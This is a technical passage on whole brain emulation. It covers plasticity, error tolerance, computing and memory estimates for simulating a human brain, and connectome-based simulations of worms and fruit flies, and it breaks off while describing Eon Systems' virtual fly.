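A brain model needs rules for how neurons respond from one millisecond to the next and for how those responses change with experience. Much of the work on neuron models concerns the millisecond-scale rules, but the learning rules may be the hardest part of building an emulation that thinks like a person.

| Process | Rough timescale | What changes |
|---|---|---|
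| Firing | Milliseconds | Voltages and currents |
| Short-term plasticity | Up to several seconds | The effect of repeated spikes at a synapse |
| Long-term plasticity | Minutes to hours to develop, then days or longer | The strength of existing synapses |
| Structural plasticity | Days to weeks | Which synapses exist |

A brain model with fixed synapses cannot form lasting memories. Sandberg and Bostrom's formula, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), gives a system's next state from its input I and its current state x(t). In a model with fixed synapses, the synaptic strengths belong to the rule f, which never changes. Only the state x can hold information about the past, and it consists of voltages, currents and perhaps some short-term changes at synapses, all of which fade within seconds. Neurons can preserve information for longer by exciting one another in a loop, which is one explanation of how people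 keep a phone number in mind, but interrupting the activity erases the information. People still remember their childhood after a general anaesthetic, so long-term memories must be stored in something more durable than ongoing activity.

The research on single neurons does not address learning, so a network that reproduces a neuron's spikes almost perfectly may contain nothing about how the neuron learns. Beniaguev and colleagues trained their networks on six-second simulations in which synapses had fixed strength. The internal memories in Spieler and colleagues' unit worked well with time constants of around 25 milliseconds.

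The case of Henry Molaison gives some idea of what an emulation would be like without long-term plasticity. In 1953 surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and repeat a short list of numbers, but he formed almost no new memories of facts or events. He could still gradually learn new movements, such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror. An emulation with fixed synapses could not do even that. It might answer a question about history as well as the original person, but it could not learn a new job or recognise someone it had met that morning, so it would fall well short of matching people across most cognitive tasks.

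Language models do a great deal with fixed weights, and they can use new information as long as it remains in the text they are working from. An emulation could similarly keep written notes. These would help it with facts and appointments, but they would be a poor substitute for learning to play the violin or for the gradual understanding that comes from working on a hard problem for months.

Finding the right equations for plasticity is difficult, though adding them to a model is easy in principle. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, needs only a short equation at each synapse. Researchers can test a firing rule by stimulating a cell and watching it for a few seconds, but a learning rule may take days to show its full effect. The outcome can depend on neuromodulators, sleep and the production of new proteins. Experimenters have derived many learning rules by stimulating neurons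 in artificial patterns, and it is unclear how well those rules describe an animal during normal behavior. Following many synapses in a living brain for weeks would help test them, but electron microscopy can't do this because it requires dead tissue.

Mistakes in a learning rule can also accumulate. Suppose a faulty rule strengthens every synapse by an extra 0.1% each hour. An hour-long test would probably not reveal the problem, but after 30 days the synapses would be about twice as strong as they should be (1.001<sup>720</sup> ≈ 2.05). Real neurons can correct such drift, for example by weakening their inputs when the neurons become too active. A model needs some version of these corrections, or it may have something like a seizure after a month even if it works well on the first day.

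Learning rules probably differ more between types of neuron than between neurons of the same type. If so, researchers could work out the rules for each type once and use them in every later model, although a faithful copy of one person might need adjustments for that person's genes.

AGI may not require the brain's own learning rules. Builders could copy the wiring of an adult brain and add a learning method from machine learning. The result would not emulate how people learn, but it might learn well enough to do human work. It is unknown whether brain wiring would learn well under a rule it did not evolve with.

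### Could some of the information be inside neurons?

Mandelbaum uses the evidence on neuromodulators to argue more broadly against relying on connectomes. He reasons that a wiring diagram isn't enough to reproduce a mind, because differences below the level of whole neurons have psychological effects. Testosterone and cortisol affect aggression, and drugs can put people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without altering any connections.

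Mandelbaum sees two ways to respond. One is to accept what he calls subneural functionalism, the view that the mind depends on functions carried out below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it. A copy would then need much more information than a connectome holds, and if it had to match the brain molecule for molecule, he thinks it would be infeasible for a long time. The other is to hold that consciousness depends on the brain's biological material itself, so a computer copy would not be conscious, however detailed it was.

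Mandelbaum is right that a connectome alone is not enough. But this is a weaker objection to brain emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom describe it, since their more detailed levels include ion channels and neurotransmitter concentrations. A model can include such details without copying every molecule. For example, it might represent a hormone circulating in the blood with only a variable for its level and a map of the cells that respond to it. Mandelbaum's examples show that a model needs facts about what happens inside neurons, but not that it needs to track each molecule.

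He also argues that a copy without feelings might have no desires, and so no reason to work. If true, this would be a serious problem for AGI. But a sufficiently detailed emulation would reproduce the causes that lead a hungry person to look for food or an ambitious one to work late, so it would act as if it had those desires whether or not it felt anything.

Neurons might also store memories in molecules inside the cell, though Mandelbaum does not make this more radical claim. Some evidence supports it. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues reported that individual cells in the cerebellum of ferrets could learn to pause their firing after a particular delay, apparently using a timer within the cell. In 2018 David Glanzman's laboratory injected RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones, and the untrained slugs' defensive reflex then lasted longer, as it did in the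 trained animals.

Both experiments involved very simple kinds of memory. The RNA may have made certain neurons generally more excitable, which is very different from transferring a memory of a specific event. Even if human memories are stored this way, a project would need to reproduce them only if it aimed to copy a particular person. A project aiming only at AGI could leave them out, as long as its model had some way of forming new ones.

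### Injury, noise and drugs

People often lose a surprising amount of brain tissue and can still talk, work and recognise their families. Even in healthy brains, synapses fail constantly and neurons fire somewhat unpredictably. This suggests that a copy of a brain could contain many mistakes and still think.

The effects of drugs suggest that human-level thinking depends on chemical details. About a tenth of a milligram of LSD can transform someone's perception for hours, and an anaesthetic can stop thought within a minute while leaving the brain's wiring intact. If small chemical changes can have such large effects, a simulated brain with slightly wrong chemistry might be permanently impaired, as if drunk or delirious.

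The two observations are compatible because independent errors mostly cancel, while systematic errors add up. Suppose a neuron receives input from 10,000 excitatory synapses of equal strength, and a model gets each strength wrong by about 20%, independently and at random. The typical error in the total input is 20% divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.2%. If the model instead makes every synapse 2% too strong, the total is 2% too high, which is ten times the typical error in the random case.

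The effect on the neuron can be even larger, because excitation and inhibition often nearly balance. If excitation is 100 units and inhibition is 95, the net input is 5. Making excitation 2% too strong raises the net input to 7, an increase of 40%. A drug can shift this balance in a similar way, because it acts on one kind of receptor wherever that receptor occurs.

Brain injury doesn't clearly belong to either category. Losing tissue from one place is hardly a random error, and the consequences depend on the location. A small stroke in the brainstem can cause a coma, while a much larger one elsewhere may leave thinking mostly intact. Survivors also recover partly because their brains reorganise, which a model with fixed synapses could not do. Injury is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a simulation can tolerate errors. The unreliability of healthy synapses is better evidence,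 but mainly of tolerance for random errors.

This suggests that a model of a typical human can tolerate fairly large errors in individual synapses but needs accurate averages for each type of cell and receptor. Those averages are also easier to check, because an error that affects every cell of one type should show up in a small sample of tissue if researchers test it under the right conditions. A copy of a particular person needs individual synapses to be more accurate, because that person's memories depend on how their synapses differ from the average.

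AGI may tolerate some systematic errors too. Millions of people take antidepressants or drink several cups of coffee a day and remain generally intelligent. An emulation with errors of a similar size might have a different temperament from the original person but still do the same job.

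## How much computing would a human brain simulation take?

The computing required depends on whether the computer must reproduce what the brain's parts do or only match what a person can do. A simulation that updates every synapse of a human brain in fine time steps needs about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, while a program that performs the same tasks as a person by any method might need only 10<sup>15</sup>. Nvidia's H100 AI chip peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on the operations it runs fastest, so the lower estimate corresponds to roughly one chip and the higher to a large data centre.

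A program that takes less computing than simulating the brain's mechanisms would be enough for AGI, but nobody knows how to derive one from a brain. Anyone who copies a brain instead has to simulate those mechanisms, at least at first.

### The roadmap's estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at most of their levels by multiplying the number of things the model tracks by the number of operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. They assumed one operation per update at level 3, ten at level 4 and a thousand from level 5 onwards.

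| Level | Things tracked | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10<sup>13</sup> connections | 100 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 1,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10<sup>15</sup> compartments | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10<sup>18</sup> concentrations | 10,000 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> |
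| 7. Proteome | 10<sup>19</sup> concentrations | 10,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10<sup>20</sup> states | 10,000 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10<sup>21</sup> states and locations | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 10. Single molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> molecules | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

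The estimates span so many orders of magnitude because smaller things are more numerous and change faster. From level 5 to level 10, the number of things grows by a factor of 10<sup>10</sup> and the number of updates by a factor of 10<sup>11</sup>, so the model needs 10<sup>21</sup> times as much computing. This problem already limits simulations of individual atoms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these usually cover less than a millionth of a second, while an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. They conclude that simulating even one neuron this way for a useful length of time is unrealistic.

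Levels 4 and 5 matter most, since most participants in the 2007 workshop thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. The table puts them a factor of 10,000 apart, but much of that gap seems to come from arithmetic errors. The inputs for level 4 multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>, not 10<sup>18</sup>. The level 5 row counts a figure of 1,000 operations per millisecond ten times per millisecond, so 10<sup>21</sup> looks more accurate than 10<sup>22</sup>. With both corrections, detailed neurons take about 100 times as much computing as simple ones.

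Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when a million dollars would buy enough computing for each level. They gave 2019 for 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s if prices followed the supercomputer trend, and 2042 if they followed the slower trend for ordinary computers. The first date was far too early. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached 1.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such machines at $600 million.

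### A worked example

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needed to simulate two models of the human brain. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and its synapses produce a current of fixed shape after each spike. The more detailed one divides every neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which repeated use temporarily strengthens or weakens a connection.

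A Tsodyks–Markram synapse has three changing quantities: the share of its neurotransmitter that is still available (*x*), the fraction of this that the next spike will release (*u*), and the current flowing into the receiving neuron (*I*). Between spikes, each of them drifts back towards a resting value. If *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that set the speed of the drift, one short time step looks like this:

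- *u* becomes *u* − *a* *u* (2 operations)
- *x* becomes *x* + *b*(1 − *x*) (3 operations)
- *I* becomes *I* − *c* *I* (2 operations)

Adding *I* to the neuron's total input takes one more operation, which makes eight. With 170 trillion synapses and steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the synapses need

1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 10,000 steps per second × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

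The neurons add little to this. A Hodgkin–Huxley compartment takes roughly 700 operations per millisecond, within the range Zanichelli and colleagues give, so 86 billion neurons with five compartments each need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, or 2% of the total. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, rounds the human-scale requirement to about 10<sup>19</sup>.

In a model of this kind, replacing the neurons with simpler integrate-and-fire units would therefore cut the computation for neurons about a hundredfold but the total by only 2%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the number of synapses and how often the computer updates them. Published synapse counts vary, and using 100 trillion instead of 170 trillion would lower the total by about 40%.

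Running the human model at 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s would take some 200,000 H100 chips, even if they never had to wait for data. Brain simulation consists of small, scattered updates, which have to run on the chip's general-purpose units at about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. An H100 reaches its peak speed only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers, as AI models do. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the human model to be within reach of xAI's Colossus cluster because its 100,000 H100s could in theory exceed 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, but that figure assumes the peak speed.

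### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of those synapse updates are unnecessary. If a synapse receives one spike per second, the model updates it 10,000 times to process a single event. Between spikes, *u* and *x* follow known exponential curves, so a computer can work out their values after any gap in one calculation. For example, if *x* was *x*<sub>0</sub> just after the last spike and a time *t* has passed, then

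*x* = 1 − (1 − *x*<sub>0</sub>) e<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>

where τ sets how fast the neurotransmitter recovers. An event-driven simulation does nothing to a synapse until a spike arrives. It then brings the synapse's variables up to date and applies the spike's effect. The current *I* does keep driving the neuron between spikes, but currents that fade at the same rate can share a running total in each compartment, so the model doesn't have to follow them one by one.

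Each of these updates costs more than a time step, perhaps 100 operations, because exponentials are slow to calculate. But at one spike per second there are far fewer of them:

1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 operations = 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.

That cuts the computing needed for the synapses by a factor of about 800. The neurons still need regular time steps, because their voltages change continuously, so they still take 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The total falls by a factor of about 44, to 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, nearly all of it for the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the event-driven method saves several orders of magnitude even in their richer model. That fits the synapses, but on these figures it looks too high for the whole simulation. They also warn that the savings can shrink in densely connected networks with high firing rates,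 because tracking so many events also takes computing.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that event-driven and time-driven simulations would be about equally fast, but their time-driven simulation does work at a synapse only when a spike crosses it. It updates every neuron at every step, while their event-driven simulation updates a neuron whenever a spike reaches it. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets about 10,000 updates per second either way. Event-driven simulation saves a lot of computing only when compared with a program that also updates every synapse at every step.

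The event-driven method doesn't reduce the computing needed for gap junctions, because no single event triggers the current through them and the model has to recalculate it at every step.

### How much computing would match the brain's abilities?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right program. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough for a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

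He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to preserve its abilities. A process inside a cell matters for those abilities only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model can leave out or summarise everything else. Carlsmith starts with how often spikes reach synapses:

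10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> arrivals per second.

In the simplest models, each arrival costs about one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the neuron's input. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses are more complicated:

10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> arrivals per second × 1 to 100 operations = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

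The simulation must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, which again gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. The top of this range is enough to run a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more than necessary.

The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate. Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow, but he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He also expects glia, neuromodulators and other kinds of signalling to add little to the total. They may be essential to thought, but they tend to be slower, less precise or less common than ordinary synaptic signalling, or their role in performing tasks is less clear.

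The event-driven version of Zanichelli and colleagues' richer model needs only about three times as much computing as the top of Carlsmith's range, and most of the difference comes from its five compartments per neuron. Much of the apparent gap between copying mechanisms and matching abilities therefore comes from counting time steps instead of spikes. The assumed firing rate also has a large effect on the estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom list Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, which assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. At one calculation per second, the same formula gives 10<sup>14</sup>.

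Other assumptions lead to much higher estimates. Carlsmith notes that the networks Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a rat neuron could suggest that simulating the whole brain requires about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Their network has about 10 million parameters and makes a prediction every millisecond. If each parameter takes one operation per prediction, simulating one neuron takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, and simulating 10<sup>11</sup> neurons takes 10<sup>21</sup>. This is 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and the whole difference comes from how much computing each neuron is assumed to require.

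That assumption now looks too pessimistic. Spieler and colleagues designed two smaller versions, with about 53,000 and 8,000 parameters, which by the same arithmetic would need about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Even these figures are calculated as if every neuron were a large cortical cell, whereas most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each. But the greater complexity of human cortical neurons could raise the estimate again.

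Carlsmith's functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up. One example is Moravec's retina calculation, which gave 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second. The brain is equivalent to between a thousand and a million retinas, depending on whether one scales by volume, energy use or number of neurons or synapses, so the whole brain comes to 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion; for example, it also anticipates movement and adapts to changing light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output might need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because the networks may be very inefficient and the retina is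 unlike the rest of the brain.

He also made an estimate from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into categories, uses about 10<sup>9</sup> operations per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that speed takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain by neuron count alone would give 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. That is surely too low, because the visual cortex does far more than sort photographs and people still recognised objects more reliably than such programs did.

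The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the computing needed. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If one FLOP can replace at least one erasure, 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s should be enough. Carlsmith finds it unlikely that the true requirement is higher, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. A digital computer might need many operations to imitate a physical process that erases very few bits.

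The communication method would infer the brain's computing capacity from how much information its parts exchange. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not vet the estimates.

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it "more likely than not" that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10<sup>21</sup>. These are his own judgements, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He adds that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole. His figures also cover only the computing needed to run the right program, and finding that program through training would take far more.

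### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

If Carlsmith's best guess is right, a single H100 can do arithmetic about as fast as a human-level program requires. But he assumes that memory and communication are never constraints, and they are for anything resembling a brain. Storing just one byte for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses takes 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the synapses alone would fill 1,250 of them.

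Computers' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than the speed at which they move data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

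This affects brain simulation more than most programs because the simulation does so little arithmetic on each number it fetches. In the richer model, a synapse needs about 16 bytes: four each for *u*, *x* and *I*, and four to identify the receiving neuron. That makes 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) for the whole brain. A time-driven simulation has to read all of it 10,000 times per second, or 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second, so supplying the data would take about nine million chips, compared with 200,000 to do the arithmetic. Careful programming could reuse some data before fetching more, but it would have to cut the reading about 45-fold before 200,000 chips were enough.

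Event-driven simulation largely solves this problem because it reads a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each arrival moves 64 bytes, simulating the whole brain requires moving about 10<sup>16</sup> bytes per second, which a few thousand chips could do at peak memory bandwidth. Real programs would need several times as many chips because the reads are scattered across memory. All the synapses must still be kept in memory, since any of them might be needed in the next millisecond.

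The spikes must also travel between chips. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies this as the main bottleneck when large networks of point neurons run on many machines. The messages are too small to use the network efficiently. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for human-scale simulation, reports an average message size of 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Such messages would use only about 4% of a link's capacity if sent individually. A human-scale run with this software sustained about 1% of the computer's peak arithmetic speed.

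CerebroSim reduces the problem by bundling messages that are going the same way. It can hold some back because spikes in a real brain also take time to reach their targets. The simulated delay averages about 76 time steps, so most spikes don't have to arrive immediately.

The software also saves memory by regenerating some of the synapse data from a formula whenever it needs them to process a spike, instead of storing them. This works when the wiring is partly random, because the same formula always returns the same random-looking connections. Sandberg and Bostrom judged an earlier simulation that used this method to be ill suited to emulation. No short formula can reproduce the wiring of a scanned brain, and synapses that change with experience have to be stored.

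### How many chips would one emulation need?

For an event-driven emulation running at the speed of a real brain, memory capacity now sets the number of chips. Suppose each synapse gets 20 bytes. That is enough to identify the receiving neuron and hold eight 16-bit numbers, including the synapse's strength, its delay, its short-term state and a few slower variables for long-term learning. Then

1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 20 bytes = 3.4 petabytes,

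which fills about 40,000 H100s. The arithmetic would need only about 5,000 of them.

The only way to make that number much smaller is to store less. Many synapses are weak, and a model might work without them. Discarding three-quarters of all synapses would reduce the total to about 10,000 chips. But nobody has shown that a brain model would still work after this, and removing only the weakest synapses would introduce a systematic error that could upset the balance between excitation and inhibition.

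A plausible range for 2026 is therefore 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for one emulation. Other estimates support this range. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, which would fill between 12,500 and 37,500 H100s. Maximilian Schons, who led work on their report, estimates 20,000 chips even for a model with the simplest neurons. Simplifying the neurons doesn't reduce the number much because nearly all the memory goes to synapses. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* adds that the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

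At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The chips alone would draw 7 to 28 megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. Chips with more memory would reduce the number required. Several large AI clusters already have enough H100-class chips to run at least one emulation, but nobody has the data to build it.

Running an emulation much faster than a real brain would be harder. At a hundred times normal speed, each 0.1-millisecond step has to finish in one microsecond. Feng and colleagues found that a message took 1.07 microseconds to cross a single link on their supercomputer, so a spike due in the next step would arrive late. More chips would not help, since they would add to the communication. Longer time steps might help, but they would make spike timing less exact.

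### What the totals leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computation needed for two models, neither of which includes long-term plasticity. How much computation plasticity would add depends on the learning rule. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity updates synapses when spikes occur. At 100 operations per spike arriving at a synapse, it would add 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, about 5% of the event-driven total. But some models of learning simulate the calcium level inside each synapse, which changes continuously. Updating that level 1,000 times per second at ten operations per update would add 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, five times the event-driven total. At 100 updates per second, it would add about half the event-driven total.

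Memory is the bigger concern. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what researchers have observed, but they also cite learning models that track more than 30 substances. Storing 30 concentrations as 16-bit numbers for every synapse would take another 10 petabytes, roughly the memory of 130,000 H100s.

The two models also omit glia and neuromodulation. Simulating neuromodulation would probably take little computing. A human brain can be divided into about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> cubes ten micrometres across, less than a hundredth of the number of synapses. Updating 50 chemicals in every cube 100 times per second, at ten operations per update, would take 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.

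Modeling neurons in more detail could raise the total much further. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron. This would matter less in a time-driven simulation, where synapses account for most of the computation. In an event-driven simulation, neurons account for most of it, and giving each neuron 500 compartments instead of five would raise the requirement from 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

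An emulation also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but these take far less computing than the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, about a thousandth of what the event-driven brain model needs.

Fitting the model may be the largest computing requirement missing from these estimates. Before an emulation can work, researchers have to adjust its unknown parameters until its activity matches recordings from real brains, which means running all or part of the model many times. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general figure for this because the amount of computing varies too much with the model, the data and the fitting method.

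## What have simulations of worm and fly brains reproduced?

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a wiring diagram of them since 1986. Nobody has managed to copy the worm's brain in the decades since, which suggests that wiring alone is not enough. The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons, and the first wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain dates only from 2024. Even so, simulations built directly from the fly's wiring have been better than worm simulations at predicting what living animals do.

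### The worm

The 1986 diagram doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly. That has to come from recordings, and worm neurons are so small that detailed electrical recordings exist for only a minority of them. Most worm neurons also don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so the integrate-and-fire model doesn't describe them. Most of the worm's neuron types have only a few cells, so an error about one cell can't average out across many others that do the same job.

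Modellers have mostly filled these gaps by adjusting the unknown values until the model moves like a worm. In *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, Izquierdo and Beer (2013) traced the paths from taste neurons to the neck's motor neurons and reduced them to a minimal circuit for steering towards salt. They found a family of models that could do this, so the right one could not be identified from the behaviour alone. *Forward and backward locomotion patterns in C. elegans* (2021) describes a network of 69 motor neurons and 95 muscle cells that produced the muscle activity for crawling in both directions. But machine learning set its connection strengths, simple on/off signals replaced the neurons that command crawling, and some head muscles never oscillated. OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the whole animal, has joined a body model to software for simulating the worm's neurons. Its 2018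 overview, *OpenWorm*, presents the result as a platform for research.

The most direct test of the wiring diagram is *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), by Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues. They used light to switch on one neuron at a time in the heads of 113 worms, and recorded calcium signals to see which other neurons responded. Altogether they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring.

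Part of the reason was chemical signalling outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that release very little neuropeptide, and some of the responses disappeared. Many of these signals had passed between neurons with no direct connection, some in less than a second. The measured map also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring diagram did.

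Predicting signals from the wiring diagram requires assumptions about the signs and strengths of connections, and wrong assumptions could account for some of the mismatches. But the mutants presumably have much the same wiring as ordinary worms, so wiring alone can't explain the signals they lost.

BAAIWorm, which a team in Beijing published in 2024, is among the most complete simulations of a worm so far. Its 136 multi-compartment neurons control a soft body in a simulated fluid. The model worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as real worms do, and its builders could remove connections to see how activity and movement changed. However, they had tuned the connection strengths until the activity of simulated neurons rose and fell together as it does in recordings, so the match with those recordings is partly a result of that tuning. BAAIWorm has only 45% of the worm's neurons, well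 short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole brain emulation. It also leaves out the signalling outside synapses that Randi and colleagues found, and any lasting change from experience. *From small brains to smart machines* (2026), a review, expects models that combine brain, body and environment to replace some slow experiments on live worms.

### Two models of the fly brain

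In October 2024, FlyWire, a consortium of laboratories and volunteers, published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain. It has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software had predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from how its synapses look under an electron microscope. The neurotransmitter usually indicates whether a neuron excites or inhibits others, information the worm diagram lacked.

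Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier release of this map into a simulation of more than 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same electrical properties. A spike changes the input *g* to the next neuron by

Δ*g* = ± *n* × 0.275 millivolts,

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two cells and the sign depends on the neurotransmitter. The input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds and the voltage with one of 20 milliseconds. A resting neuron has to rise by 7 millivolts to fire. On these figures, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act on it at once.

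The model had one free parameter, which the researchers set to 0.275 so that activating sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9 fire. MN9 is a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Because the model was fitted to produce this response, it doesn't count as a successful prediction. The researchers tested the model by using it to predict which other neurons respond to sugar or water, which ones feeding requires, and which ones make the proboscis extend when activated. They checked these predictions in living flies, for example by switching on particular neurons with light, and most were right. The model also identified the small circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

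This is good evidence that wiring explains a lot about short paths from the senses to the muscles. The model is less suited to other questions. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibition has no ongoing activity to reduce. The review *Connectomes* (2026) adds that mistakes in predicting neurotransmitters carry over into the simulation. It concludes that such models can predict the behaviour of groups of neurons but not of single cells.

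Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues dealt with the unknown values differently in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They modelled 64 types of neuron in the fly's motion-detecting pathway and assumed that the same wiring repeats across the eye. Neurons of the same type shared their electrical properties, which left 734 unknown values for tens of thousands of neurons. They then trained the network to detect motion in video, without using any recordings from flies.

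Researchers trained 50 versions of a simulated fly visual pathway to detect motion, then compared the simulated neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The versions that performed best on the task generally reproduced what biologists had found, including which cells respond to movement in one direction. This method relies on the assumption that the pathway evolved to detect motion, which is reasonable. It would be much harder to choose a task that could determine the unknown values in a simulation of a whole brain, especially a human one.

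### The Eon fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, explains that the fly joins Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two run in a loop:

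1. An event in the virtual world activates sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few output neurons that the team picked by hand. Two of them (DNa01 and DNa02) control turning, another (oDN1) sets forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. A further group starts the grooming.
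4. Controllers trained to imitate real flies convert these commands into joint movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

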